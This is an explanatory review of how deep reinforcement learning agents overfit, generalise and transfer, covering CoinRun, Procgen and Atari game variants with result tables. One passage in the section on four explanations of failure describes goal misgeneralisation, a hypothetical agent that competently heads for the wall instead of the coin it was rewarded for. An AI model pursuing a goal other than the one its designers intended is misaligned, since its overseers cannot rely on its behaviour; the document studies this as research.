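# Transfer, generalisation and overfitting in deep reinforcement learning: what scores show and what measuring representations adds

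## What overfitting, generalisation and transfer mean for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, tries actions in an environment, often a game or a simulated robot, and learns to favour those that bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and the agent learns through changes to the network's weights. Such agents can become very good at the environment they practise in, but the skill may not carry over to others. An agent generalises if it does well in situations it never trained on. It overfits if it does well in training by relying on features that do not hold in new situations. Transfer is a broader term for any use of what an agent learned on one task when it faces another.

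### A platform game as the example

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a simple game, CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie in between, and touching one kills the character. The episode ends when the character reaches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

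At each step the agent receives an observation, here a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character, and picks an action, such as running right or jumping. The game then returns the next image and a reward. The reward is zero unless the agent reaches the coin, which is worth 10 points in later versions of the game.

The return is the total reward of an episode, so in CoinRun it is either 10 or 0. During training most methods count later rewards for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the discounted return as

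G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Cobbe and colleagues set γ at 0.999 for CoinRun, where a near-perfect player needs between 50 and 500 steps. A coin 50 steps away then counts for about 9.5 points and a coin 500 steps away for about 6.1, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. The scores that researchers publish usually leave the discount out.

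A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, often by giving each action a probability, such as 0.7 for jumping and 0.2 for running right. A value function estimates the total future reward from a given situation. In CoinRun, this is ten times the probability of reaching the coin, discounted for delay. The value is close to 10 when the agent is on the last stretch of open ground before the coin, and close to 0 when it is in mid-air above a monster.

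Two training methods come up often in this field. One is DQN, introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). It trains a network to estimate, for each action, the return that follows if the agent takes that action now. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random move. Training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted highest estimate for the next screen.

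*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduces PPO, which directly adjusts the probability of each action. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than a learned value function predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. To limit each step, once an action's probability has moved by more than a set proportion in the favoured direction, commonly 20 per cent, moving it further does not improve the training objective.

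### Families of levels and the train-test gap

CoinRun generates each level from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. The game is therefore a very large family of levels that share their rules and come from one distribution. Such a family is formally called a contextual Markov decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which each level is a separate decision problem, and a "context" (here the seed) determines which level the agent faces and stays fixed for the whole episode. Murphy distinguishes between generalising to unfamiliar situations within a known level and generalising to levels the agent has never seen. The second is harder, and is the kind discussed here.

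Researchers test whether an agent generalises by borrowing the standard practice of supervised learning, which is machine learning from labelled examples. They train the agent on levels generated from one set of seeds, stop the training, and run the agent on levels from other seeds. Different seeds can still produce the same level. In a puzzle benchmark that *RLiD* (2026) examines, 104 of the 124 distinct test boards were also among the boards that the training seeds produce.

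With N training levels and M held-out ones, the train-test gap is a difference of two averages:

gap = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N − (R′₁ + R′₂ + … + R′_M) / M

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, define generalisation error as an agent's average return on its training levels minus its average return on held-out levels. For example, an agent that trains on 200 CoinRun levels and then collects the coin on 190 of them would have an average return of 9.5, at 10 points per coin. If it collected the coin on 70 of 100 held-out levels, its average there would be 7.0 and its generalisation error 2.5 points.

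That gap means little on its own. A policy that presses buttons at random does equally badly everywhere, so its gap is likely to be about zero, as Kirk and colleagues point out. Random play also collects some coins by luck. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) measured its average return on held-out CoinRun levels at 3.28, and argues that every gap should be reported with a random-play score. An agent that scores 5.8 in training and 3.3 on held-out levels has the same gap of 2.5 as the agent above. But its held-out score is about the same as random play, so nothing it learned carried over to the new levels, while the agent above kept well over half of its advantage over chance.

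The held-out levels discussed so far come from the same generator, with the same settings, as the training levels. A harder test also changes the distribution of levels, for instance by moving the coin away from the right-hand end, where it always was in training. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) sorts approaches to generalisation by the part of the decision problem that varies, such as the observations, the dynamics or the rewards. An agent may cope with one kind of change and fail under another, so a claim that it generalises needs to specify the kind of change.

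### Why early benchmarks could not show overfitting

For years the field's main benchmark was a collection of Atari 2600 games from the 1970s and 1980s. Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on seven of them, one network per game, and then scored each network on the game it had trained on. This was normal practice, and researchers did the same with the simulated robots of MuJoCo, the other common benchmark. When the training and test environments are the same, the two averages in the formula estimate the same quantity, so the gap is zero however the agent earns its points.

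Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that each game in the Atari emulator began in the same state, and that the state and the action together determined what followed. An agent could therefore score highly by memorising a good sequence of button presses, without reacting to the screen. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that a simulator is a finite, deterministic program whose only noise comes from its random seed. With a fixed seed and enough practice, they argue, a learning method will exhaust that noise, so "in effect, memorization is inevitable."

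Researchers knew of the problem and had partial answers to it. Mnih and colleagues made their agents take a random action 5 per cent of the time during scoring, which would disrupt a purely memorised sequence. Machado and colleagues recommended "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. Both measures test whether an agent can recover from small disturbances in a familiar environment, but not whether it can handle an unfamiliar one. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the standard remedies for overfitting were rare in deep reinforcement learning because, with no gap between training and test performance to measure, they brought no visible benefit.

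### Encoders, heads and three kinds of transfer

A score doesn't show how the network processes observations, and describing that takes a few more terms. A CoinRun image consists of 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels in three colours), and the early layers of the network reduce them to a much shorter list, which has 256 entries in Keshari's agents. This list is the representation, meaning the activations that a chosen layer produces for an observation. The layers that produce it form the encoder. The layers that turn it into actions or values form the head, and a PPO agent has one head for each job, the actor for actions and the critic for values (some designs give the two entirely separate networks). The boundary between encoder and head is partly a matter of choice. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022)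 defines the representation by its purpose, as the part of the network whose job is to make later learning easier.

With the network in two pieces, the kinds of transfer differ in what the experimenter holds fixed.

| | Encoder on the new task | Head on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | Old weights, fixed | Old weights, fixed |
| Fine-tuning | Old weights, free to change | Usually old weights, free to change |
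| Frozen transfer | Old weights, fixed | New weights, trained from a random start |
| Learning from scratch (for comparison) | Random start, free to change | Random start, free to change |

The train-test gap measures zero-shot transfer, in which the whole agent is tested on a new level without further training and the result is a score. In the other two arrangements, the agent trains on the new task, so the result is a comparison of learning curves. The old weights have helped only if the agent learns faster or reaches a higher final score than a network that starts from scratch. Old weights can also slow learning down, an effect called negative transfer.

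Success after fine-tuning is hard to interpret because every weight can change. A long enough run can overwrite what the encoder learned on the first task, so the final score may depend little on that task. Frozen transfer avoids this problem by keeping the encoder fixed and training only a new head. If the head learns quickly, the useful information was already in the representation. Wang and colleagues call this "perhaps the clearest and sternest evaluation" of prior learning. However, an encoder that needs only a slight adjustment can fail this test just as a useless one does.

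A probe examines a representation more directly than frozen transfer, which still measures it through a score. The experimenter records the representation for many observations, along with some quantity for each, such as the distance from the character to the coin. A small model is then trained to predict that quantity from the representation alone, with the agent's weights frozen. If the predictions are also accurate on new observations, the representation contains the distance in a readable form, though the head may not use it.

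### Four explanations of one failure

Suppose an agent collects the coin on 95 per cent of its training levels, for an average return of 9.5. Its designers then test it zero-shot on 100 new levels, where the coin may lie anywhere the character can reach, and it collects the coin on 55 of them. At least four things could have gone wrong on the other 45.

The agent may not detect the relevant object. Perhaps the backdrop in those 45 levels is close to the colour of the monsters, so the encoder produces nearly the same representation whether or not a monster is on the screen. No head could then learn to avoid the monsters, because its input lacks the information it needs.

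Alternatively, the agent may have memorised its training levels. In that case, its policy is effectively a store of jump sequences, each tied to landmarks in a particular level. On 55 of the new levels, the terrain is similar enough to a training level for a stored sequence to work. On the rest, the character jumps for platforms that were in the training level but are not in the new one.

A different agent might detect everything that matters but map it to the wrong actions. Its representation contains the positions of the coin and every monster on all 100 levels. But the coin was never on a high ledge in training, and when it is on one, the head outputs a jump that is too short and the agent lands among the monsters.

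Finally, the agent may pursue another goal. In training, the coin always lay next to the right-hand wall, so reaching the wall earned as much as reaching the coin. This agent crosses all 100 new levels without dying and picks up 55 coins because they happened to lie in its path. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent still acts competently in the new situation but towards a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

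Each of the four agents averages 5.5 points on the new levels, and each has a train-test gap of 4.0. Their scores are identical because the coin is the only source of reward, so dying at the first monster counts the same as an otherwise flawless run that misses the coin. An agent could plausibly collect the coin on 55 per cent of levels without seeking it. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes a script that only moves right, with random jumps, and collected the coin on 55.5 per cent of levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for a trained agent.

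Watching the agent play helps distinguish some of these explanations. Langosco and colleagues count episodes in which the character reaches the end without the coin separately from those in which it dies or gets stuck, which would identify the wall-seeking agent. The other three agents all die, and their deaths look similar on video. The explanations can also overlap. An agent that has memorised its levels never needed to detect monsters, so it may also be unable to detect them. A wall-seeking agent may or may not represent the coin's position.

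These agents need different repairs even though their returns are identical. More varied backdrops would help the agent that cannot see the monsters, and a larger set of training levels would help the one that memorised. A new head on the old encoder might be enough for the agent that jumps short. The wall-seeking agent needs training levels where the coin is away from the wall, and more levels of the old kind would not improve it. To choose a repair, a designer has to know what the encoder registers and what the head does with it. How much of this can the designer learn by measuring the representation?

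## CoinRun and Procgen: how many training levels an agent needs

The first large experiments on overfitting, from 2018 and 2019, recorded only returns. Researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels, ran them on new levels and compared their average returns. Most later work uses the test that came out of these studies, in which an agent trains on a few hundred levels and is scored on unseen ones.

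### Mazes with random rewards

An agent with a perfect training score may have learned the rules of the game or memorised an answer for each level. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) separated these possibilities by removing the rules that an agent could learn. Its agents moved through small grid mazes, collecting objects with a positive reward and avoiding objects with a negative one. The best possible return was 2.1 in every maze. An agent lost a point if it ran out of time, so an untrained agent could expect to score below zero.

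In the ordinary mazes, every object of a given kind gave the same reward. In the altered mazes, the experimenters flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability p and kept the same flips whenever that maze was reused. At p = 0.5, an object's appearance carries no information about its reward, so an agent can score well only by remembering which objects are good in which maze. The test mazes kept their ordinary rewards. The table gives the average returns of the best agents on the simplest type of maze.

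| Training mazes | Ordinary rewards: training | Ordinary rewards: test | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The agents memorised 1,000 mazes with random rewards almost perfectly, so a perfect training score on 1,000 levels is no evidence that an agent has learned a rule. But the same network, trained on 1,000 ordinary mazes, also did almost perfectly on new ones, so a network that can memorise does not necessarily do so when there is a rule to learn. A larger network memorised more of the random mazes (1.6 instead of 1.2 with 10,000 mazes) and generalised just as well on the ordinary ones.

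The type of network mattered more than its size. These agents used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Agents with fully connected networks, which have separate weights for each position, matched their score of 2.1 on 1,000 ordinary training mazes but scored only 1.6 on new ones, compared with 2.0 for the convolutional agents. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues suggest that convolution helps because it builds in the assumption that an object means the same thing wherever it is, which is true of the ordinary mazes.

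They also checked whether the noise that Atari researchers add during scoring can reveal that an agent has memorised its training mazes. They ran trained agents on those mazes with sticky actions, which repeated the previous move a quarter of the time, or from random starting positions. Agents that failed on new mazes still scored well with either kind of noise. A repeated move shifts the agent only slightly off its route, and the networks still chose good moves after such shifts without any special training. Adding the noise during training raised test scores a little, but agents could still fit random rewards almost perfectly.

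Zhang, Ballas and Pineau ran similar tests on simple control tasks, where each seed gives a different starting state, and found that far fewer seeds were enough. About 10 closed the gap between training and test scores in Acrobot, a task with a jointed pendulum, and 5 were enough in Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball into a box. Harder tasks needed more seeds. When Thrower had five boxes and the agent was told which one to aim for, it overfitted even with 100 seeds.

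Their memorisation test multiplied the reward in some regions of the task by random numbers, which stayed fixed for each seed. In the pole-balancing task Cartpole, an agent trained on one seed learned the random rewards. With 100 seeds, the network could not memorise them all and learned the true reward instead, until they randomised every region. Cartpole is a lenient test, though. They note that any policy that earns positive reward with the altered rewards will also do well on the original task.

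### Overfitting to a level generator

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) wrote programs to generate new levels for arcade games that each had five human-designed levels. In their version of Zelda, the player has to pick up a key and leave through a door without being killed. An agent trained on one human-designed level for 60 million steps scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On the other four human-designed levels it scored between −0.58 and 0.07, which was worse than random play on three of them.

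Training on generated levels helped mainly on levels from the same generator. In Frogs, a version of Frogger, agents that trained only on the hardest setting learned nothing. Others started on easy levels, and the difficulty went up slightly after each win and down after each loss. These agents won 57 per cent of new generated levels at the hardest setting, but scored 0.00 on all five human-designed levels. An agent can therefore score as well on new levels from one generator as on its training levels, and still fail on human-designed levels of the same game.

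### The CoinRun curves

Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun to be simple enough for existing methods to master, given enough levels and training time. They trained nine agents with PPO. Eight had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and each episode used a random level from the agent's set. The ninth had no fixed set, and each episode used a new seed from a pool of about 4 billion. After training each agent for 256 million steps, the researchers measured how often it collected the coin over 10,000 episodes on new levels, with no further training. They repeated the whole experiment five times with fresh training sets.

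Cobbe and colleagues report that an episode lasts about 100 steps, so each agent played roughly 2 million episodes. An agent trained on 100 levels therefore played each level about 20,000 times, and one trained on 16,000 levels played each about 125 times.

The experimenters first used Nature-CNN, a network with three convolutional layers, and then repeated the experiment with IMPALA-CNN, which has 15 layers. The table shows the percentage of levels on which the agents collected the coin.

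| Training levels | 3 layers: training | 3 layers: new levels | 15 layers: training | 15 layers: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues found that agents with the three-layer network overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and still overfitted somewhat with 16,000. Agents trained on 16,000 levels collected the coin on 87.6 per cent of new levels, compared with 90.0 per cent for agents trained on unlimited levels. Both level counts were surprisingly high at the time, because earlier work on transfer had used far fewer training environments.

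Between 100 and 16,000 training levels, the gap between training and test scores shrank by 31 points. About a third of that came from a fall in the training score, and the rest from a rise in the test score. A small network cannot fit thousands of levels individually, so it loses some of its success on familiar levels as it improves on new ones.

The 4,000-level threshold depends on the network as well as on CoinRun. With 4,000 training levels, the generalisation gap was under 2 points for the deeper network and almost 12 for the three-layer network. With 100 levels, the two networks did equally badly on new levels, so depth helped only when the training set was varied enough.

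The number of training levels an agent needs also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues added a memory to agents with the 15-layer encoder and tested them on RandomMazes, where an agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 per cent of those mazes and 87 per cent of new ones. The gap disappeared only when the number of training mazes reached 128,000.

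### Repairs borrowed from supervised learning

Collecting more levels can reduce overfitting, and so can regularisation, which means changing training to discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Cobbe and colleagues tried several kinds of regularisation on the 15-layer network with 500 training levels. Without regularisation, the network succeeded on about 80 per cent of new levels, about 18 points below the 98 per cent it scored when trained on unlimited levels.

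L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, worked best with a penalty of 0.0001. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, worked best at 10 per cent. Both narrowed the gap, but L2 narrowed it more. Data augmentation, which involved painting randomly coloured rectangles over parts of each image, also gave a clear improvement. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer using the average and spread of the current batch of data. The paper plots the gains without listing scores, so the results are better for ranking the methods than for giving exact figures.

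Two ways of making the agent's behaviour more random each improved generalisation more than any of the four standard methods: replacing some of its chosen actions with random ones, and increasing the reward that PPO gives for keeping the action probabilities spread out. This is compatible with the maze experiments, where noise did little, because their main finding was that noise fails to stop an agent from memorising random rewards, which no rule can predict. CoinRun does have a rule to learn, and an agent gains more from learning it when random actions keep pushing the agent off its usual path.

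Combining L2 regularisation, data augmentation and batch normalisation was only slightly better than using one of them. Cobbe and colleagues take this as a sign that the three address similar underlying causes, though the scores don't show what those causes are.

### Procgen: the same test in 16 games

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games, to find out whether the CoinRun results were typical. The first game is a revised CoinRun. All the games use the same image size and the same 15 actions, and a generator sets the layout, artwork and object positions. In Miner, the player digs through dirt to collect diamonds while avoiding falling boulders, then leaves through an exit. In Heist, the player finds coloured keys in a maze, opens the matching locks and takes a gem. StarPilot is a side-scrolling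 shooter, and in FruitBot a robot collects fruit and avoids other objects.

In the Procgen experiments, PPO agents trained for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game and needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores.

In many of the games, the training score rose as the training set grew beyond a certain size, whereas in supervised learning it usually falls. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, because a large set contains levels of many difficulties and skills learned on the easy ones help with the hard ones. In eight of the games, they also trained PPO agents on a single hard level where random play almost never finds a reward. Those agents still scored zero after 200 million steps.

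Another experiment imitated the way agents train on Atari games. Each episode started at the same level, and the agent moved through the others in a fixed order until it failed. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress". Shuffling the levels at test time showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

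Training on 10,000 levels for every comparison would be expensive, so the designers recommend two cheaper protocols. One uses 500 hard levels and 200 million steps, and takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor. The other uses 200 easy levels and 25 million steps, and takes about 3 hours. To combine games with different scoring, they convert each return R to a normalised score:

normalised score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

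R_max is roughly the best achievable return, and R_min is the return of an agent trained with its images blanked out. In CoinRun R_min is 5 out of 10, so a blind agent collects the coin on about half the levels. If that also held for the 2019 version of the game, agents trained on 100 levels, which solved 67 per cent of new levels, did only about 17 percentage points better than a blind agent.

### Procgen results from 2025 and 2026

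Researchers still use the protocol that needs less compute. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, a paper from August 2026, trains on the first 200 easy levels of each game and tests on all later ones.

One of the clearest recent gains on new levels came from a small change to the 15-layer network. The network's convolutional part outputs a set of grids, each recording where in the image some feature appears. The original design joins all the grid cells into one long list, so the next layer has separate weights for every position. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) instead averages each grid into a single number. Across all 16 games, its largest network scored 17 per cent higher on new levels than the largest original network, with 35 per cent fewer parameters.

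The two designs performed similarly on easy training levels and differed mainly on new levels. The gain was largest in games where the view is not centred on the character, so objects appear in more varied positions. Trumpp and colleagues think the averaging helps because it makes the network less sensitive to where objects are. This fits the maze results, where a network that treated all positions alike also did better on new levels. Another approach gives the actor and the critic separate networks.

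In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, on Procgen. After 50 million steps, Dreamer outperformed both PPG, a refinement of PPO, and Rainbow, a refinement of DQN. The agents trained on the hard setting with unlimited levels, so they had no fixed set to overfit to. The result shows how fast Dreamer learns when the levels keep changing, but not how well it would do after training on 200 levels.

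*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) also trains agents inside a learned model, but builds the model from recorded play and selects which situations the agent practises. On held-out levels, its agents scored up to 56 per cent higher in Jumper and 38 per cent higher in Maze than those from a simpler version with imagined episodes of fixed length. The results of these studies cannot be ranked against each other because the studies differ in difficulty, training data and number of steps.

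### The random floor and the choice of action

A Procgen score also depends on how the agent's actions are chosen during the test, which papers rarely discuss. The experimenter can sample from a PPO agent's action probabilities, as in training, or always take the most probable action (greedy or argmax selection). The choice hardly matters if one action nearly always has a probability close to 1. But if the network gives its highest probability, 22 per cent, to moving left and 20 per cent to moving right, an agent that samples will do both, while a greedy agent will always go left, even if something blocks the way.

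Keshari measured the effect in eight Procgen games. For each game, he trained six PPO agents, using two encoder designs with three random seeds each, on 200 easy levels for 8 million steps. He then ran each agent on 100 held-out levels under both rules and compared the results with the random floor, which is the return of uniformly random play on the same levels. The table shows the held-out returns in five of the games.

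| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, agents that sampled their actions scored 5.1 times the floor. When the same networks always took their most probable action (the greedy policy), they scored below the floor in all six cases. A researcher who tested only the greedy policy would conclude that the agents were worse than random on new levels. In FruitBot the greedy policy did better, so no fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other.

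Keshari considers two explanations for the collapse in Miner. A greedy agent may get stuck repeating a failing sequence that random variation would break. Alternatively, the cause may be that several of Procgen's actions can have the same effect. In Miner, three actions move the player left, so the probability of going left is split between them and a greedy agent can choose a less probable move instead. To test this second explanation, he added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before picking the most probable one. The scores in Miner and Heist stayed below the floor, which makes getting stuck the more likely explanation, though he did not test that directly.

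In Heist, an agent scores 10 points for getting the gem and nothing otherwise, so its mean score divided by 10 is its success rate. The sampled agents completed about 29 per cent of held-out levels, random play about 32 per cent and the greedy agents about 5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between sampled and random play runs from −0.86 to +0.31 points, so these results do not distinguish the sampled agents from chance.

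Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects to see how researchers choose an agent's actions during testing. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample their PPO-type agents' actions. In nine, the line of code that runs the test does not specify how to choose actions, so the projects inherit sampling from a default or from the training code. Six report a running average over recent episodes during training, which mixes results from several versions of the agent. Keshari found no project that scored training and held-out levels by different procedures, and he does not claim that any published result is wrong.

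*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), however, scores its Procgen agents with greedy actions instead of sampled ones, on the same 200 levels they trained on. Its scores measure how well an agent learned those levels, but they are not comparable with sampled scores on new levels.

Keshari's agents are weak. They trained for eight million steps, about a third of the recommended amount, and their normalised score on held-out levels averaged only 0.19. More fully trained agents usually have more decisive policies, so the choice of rule may matter less for them. The study also covers only half the Procgen games and one training method, and its six agents per game are too few to establish moderate differences.

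Random play is also a weak baseline. In CoinRun, random play scored 3.28 and the sampled agents scored 5.72, but Procgen's blind agent scores about 5. By that measure, an agent could gain about 70 per cent of the sampled agents' advantage over random play without seeing the screen. Keshari acknowledges that a blind agent would be a stricter baseline.

### Which readings of a gap survive

Keshari trained agents on three of the games for the full 25 million steps. The gap between sampled returns on training and held-out levels widened in all three.

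| Game | 8M steps: training | 8M steps: held-out | Gap | 25M steps: training | 25M steps: held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.2 | 29.98 | 27.87 | 2.1 |
| FruitBot | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.2 | 26.88 | 20.96 | 5.9 |
| Heist | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.5 | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.9 |

In StarPilot, the agents improved a lot on held-out levels and even more on training levels, so the gap widened even though they generalised better. FruitBot is closer to overfitting in the usual sense, because the held-out score fell while the training score rose. In Heist, the agents improved only on training levels and stayed at chance on held-out levels. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not explain all of the change.

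If the training score is well above the floor, a large gap between training and test scores shows that part of the training score depended on those particular levels. A small gap means little by itself. Keshari's CoinRun agents had a gap of 0.02 points after 8 million steps because they did poorly on both the training and test levels, while the 15-layer agents of 2019 had almost no gap with a 98 per cent success rate.

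Ranking methods by the gap between their training and held-out scores is riskier. In Heist, after 25 million steps, one encoder's gap was 1.06 points smaller than the other's. The difference was statistically clear, but both encoders' held-out scores were close to random play. It is better to compare held-out scores, reported with the random-play score and the rule for choosing actions.

Even a well-measured score does not show why an agent failed. The Heist agents took the gem on 69 per cent of their training levels. They may have memorised routes through those mazes, or they may be unable to pick out keys in unfamiliar ones, and their returns fit both explanations. High scores can also be ambiguous, because an agent that collects the coin on 98 per cent of new CoinRun levels could still be heading only for the wall.

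## Atari game variants: how well a trained network carries over

Procgen tests an agent on new levels of a game whose rules stay the same, while Atari cartridges make it possible to test an agent on altered versions of a familiar game. The Atari 2600 had one switch for the game mode and another for difficulty, and designers used them to fit several versions of a game onto one cartridge. A version might have faster cars, invisible enemies or a wider ship that is easier to hit. Machado and colleagues gave agents access to both switches but published no scores for the extra versions.

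*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) proposed these versions as a test of generalisation. In the emulator, 48 games have more than one version, with 414 versions in all. The console's hardware was so limited that the versions of a game could not differ much, and similar strategies work in all of them, at least for a human player. The games' designers made the versions to entertain people, so no researcher chose the changes to suit a method. But a game has fewer than ten versions on average, which is too few to find out how many an agent needs to train on.

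### DQN in four versions of Freeway

In Freeway, the player has 2 minutes and 16 seconds to guide a chicken across ten lanes of traffic as many times as possible, scoring a point for each crossing. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on the default version for 50 million frames and then ran it on three others. In "changing speeds", the cars look the same but some speed up and slow down. "Heavy traffic" adds buses and extra vehicles, and everything moves faster. "Heavy traffic, hard" also sends the chicken back to the start after a collision, instead of back one lane.

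They trained a second set of agents with dropout and L2 regularisation, then fine-tuned both sets on the new versions. The table gives average scores over five runs. Its first row is the score for repeating the single best action throughout, presumably "up" in Freeway.

| Training | Changing speeds | Heavy traffic | Heavy traffic, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one action repeated) | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
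| Default version only | 15.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Default version only, regularised | 20.6 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| New version only, 50M frames | 29.9 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| New version only, 100M frames | 32.8 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Default, then 50M frames of fine-tuning | 31.4 | 22.5 | 17.4 |
| Default, then 50M frames of fine-tuning, regularised | 32.2 | 25.4 | 25.4 |

DQN scored 31.4 on the default version, half that when some cars changed speed, and almost nothing in heavy traffic. Its score in heavy traffic rose early in training and then fell while the agent was still improving on the default version, the usual sign of overfitting. With regularisation, the heavy-traffic score kept rising through most of training, but the default score was lower, at 25.9.

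Fine-tuning brought much larger gains. In heavy traffic, the regularised network reached 25.4 after 100 million frames in total, while a network trained only on heavy traffic for the same number of frames reached 7.5. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that regularisation helps DQN learn "more general features".

The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that the network carries over a tendency to move up. In both heavy-traffic versions, the regularised agent's zero-shot score is about what a player would get by holding the joystick up. The agent does clearly better than that only with changing speeds. This tendency could also explain much of the gain from fine-tuning. A network with random weights rarely gets a chicken across heavy traffic, so it has few rewards to learn from, while one that already tends to move up collects rewards from the start. Farebrother and colleagues raise this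 possibility for the unregularised network.

One of their experiments helps to separate the two accounts. DQN's network has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. They copied only some layers of the regularised network, gave the rest random weights and trained the whole network on the new version. With only the convolutional layers copied, the heavy-traffic score was 0.7, no better than starting from scratch. Copying the first fully connected layer as well raised it to 4.9, and copying the entire network raised it to 25.4. The benefit in heavy traffic therefore depended on the final layer, which turns features into action values.

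Space Invaders gave the opposite result. In a version with moving shields, copying just the convolutional layers gave a score of 998, compared with 754 for training from scratch and 1,034 for copying the whole network. Reusable features are a good explanation for the benefit of copying in this version, but a poor explanation for it in the heavy-traffic version of Freeway.

### Moving layers between games

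Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, moved layers between different games. They trained Rainbow agents on Berzerk, Krull and River Raid until each matched the best published score. They then copied the first two or four of the network's five layers into a new network, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained it on one of the three games. They froze the copied layers in half the trials and let them change in the other half. As a check on the method, they gave some networks layers trained on the same game.

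| Game played | Four frozen layers from the same game | Two frozen layers | Copied layers free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | No better than scratch | Little difference | Little difference |
| Krull | Faster and higher than scratch | Layers from Krull or Berzerk beat scratch | Better than scratch from every source |
| River Raid | No useful policy | Layers from River Raid did worst | Scratch still best |

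Two frozen layers from a network trained on Berzerk helped an agent learn Krull, but layers from a network trained on Krull did not help with Berzerk. Tyo and Lipton suggest that the hard part of Berzerk is learning what to do, while much of the work in Krull is learning a useful representation.

The River Raid results make that reading doubtful. An agent with four frozen layers from a strong River Raid player has only its last layer to learn. Suitable weights for that layer exist, because the original agent had them, but training failed to find them. The new agent did poorly even though the copied layers contained the necessary information, and the same could be true of Berzerk. Tyo and Lipton cite work on image classifiers in which layers that had trained together became hard to train once separated. They ran each combination only three times, on three games, and describe their conclusions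 as preliminary.

### All 72 versions of three games

DQN was already an old method by then, and a stronger agent might carry over better. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) used Rainbow-IQN, a later refinement of DQN, on every version of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. They described each version as a combination of separate changes. Space Invaders has five, each on or off: a wider cannon for the player, moving shields, zigzagging bombs, faster bombs and invisible invaders. This gives 32 versions of Space Invaders, compared with 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway.

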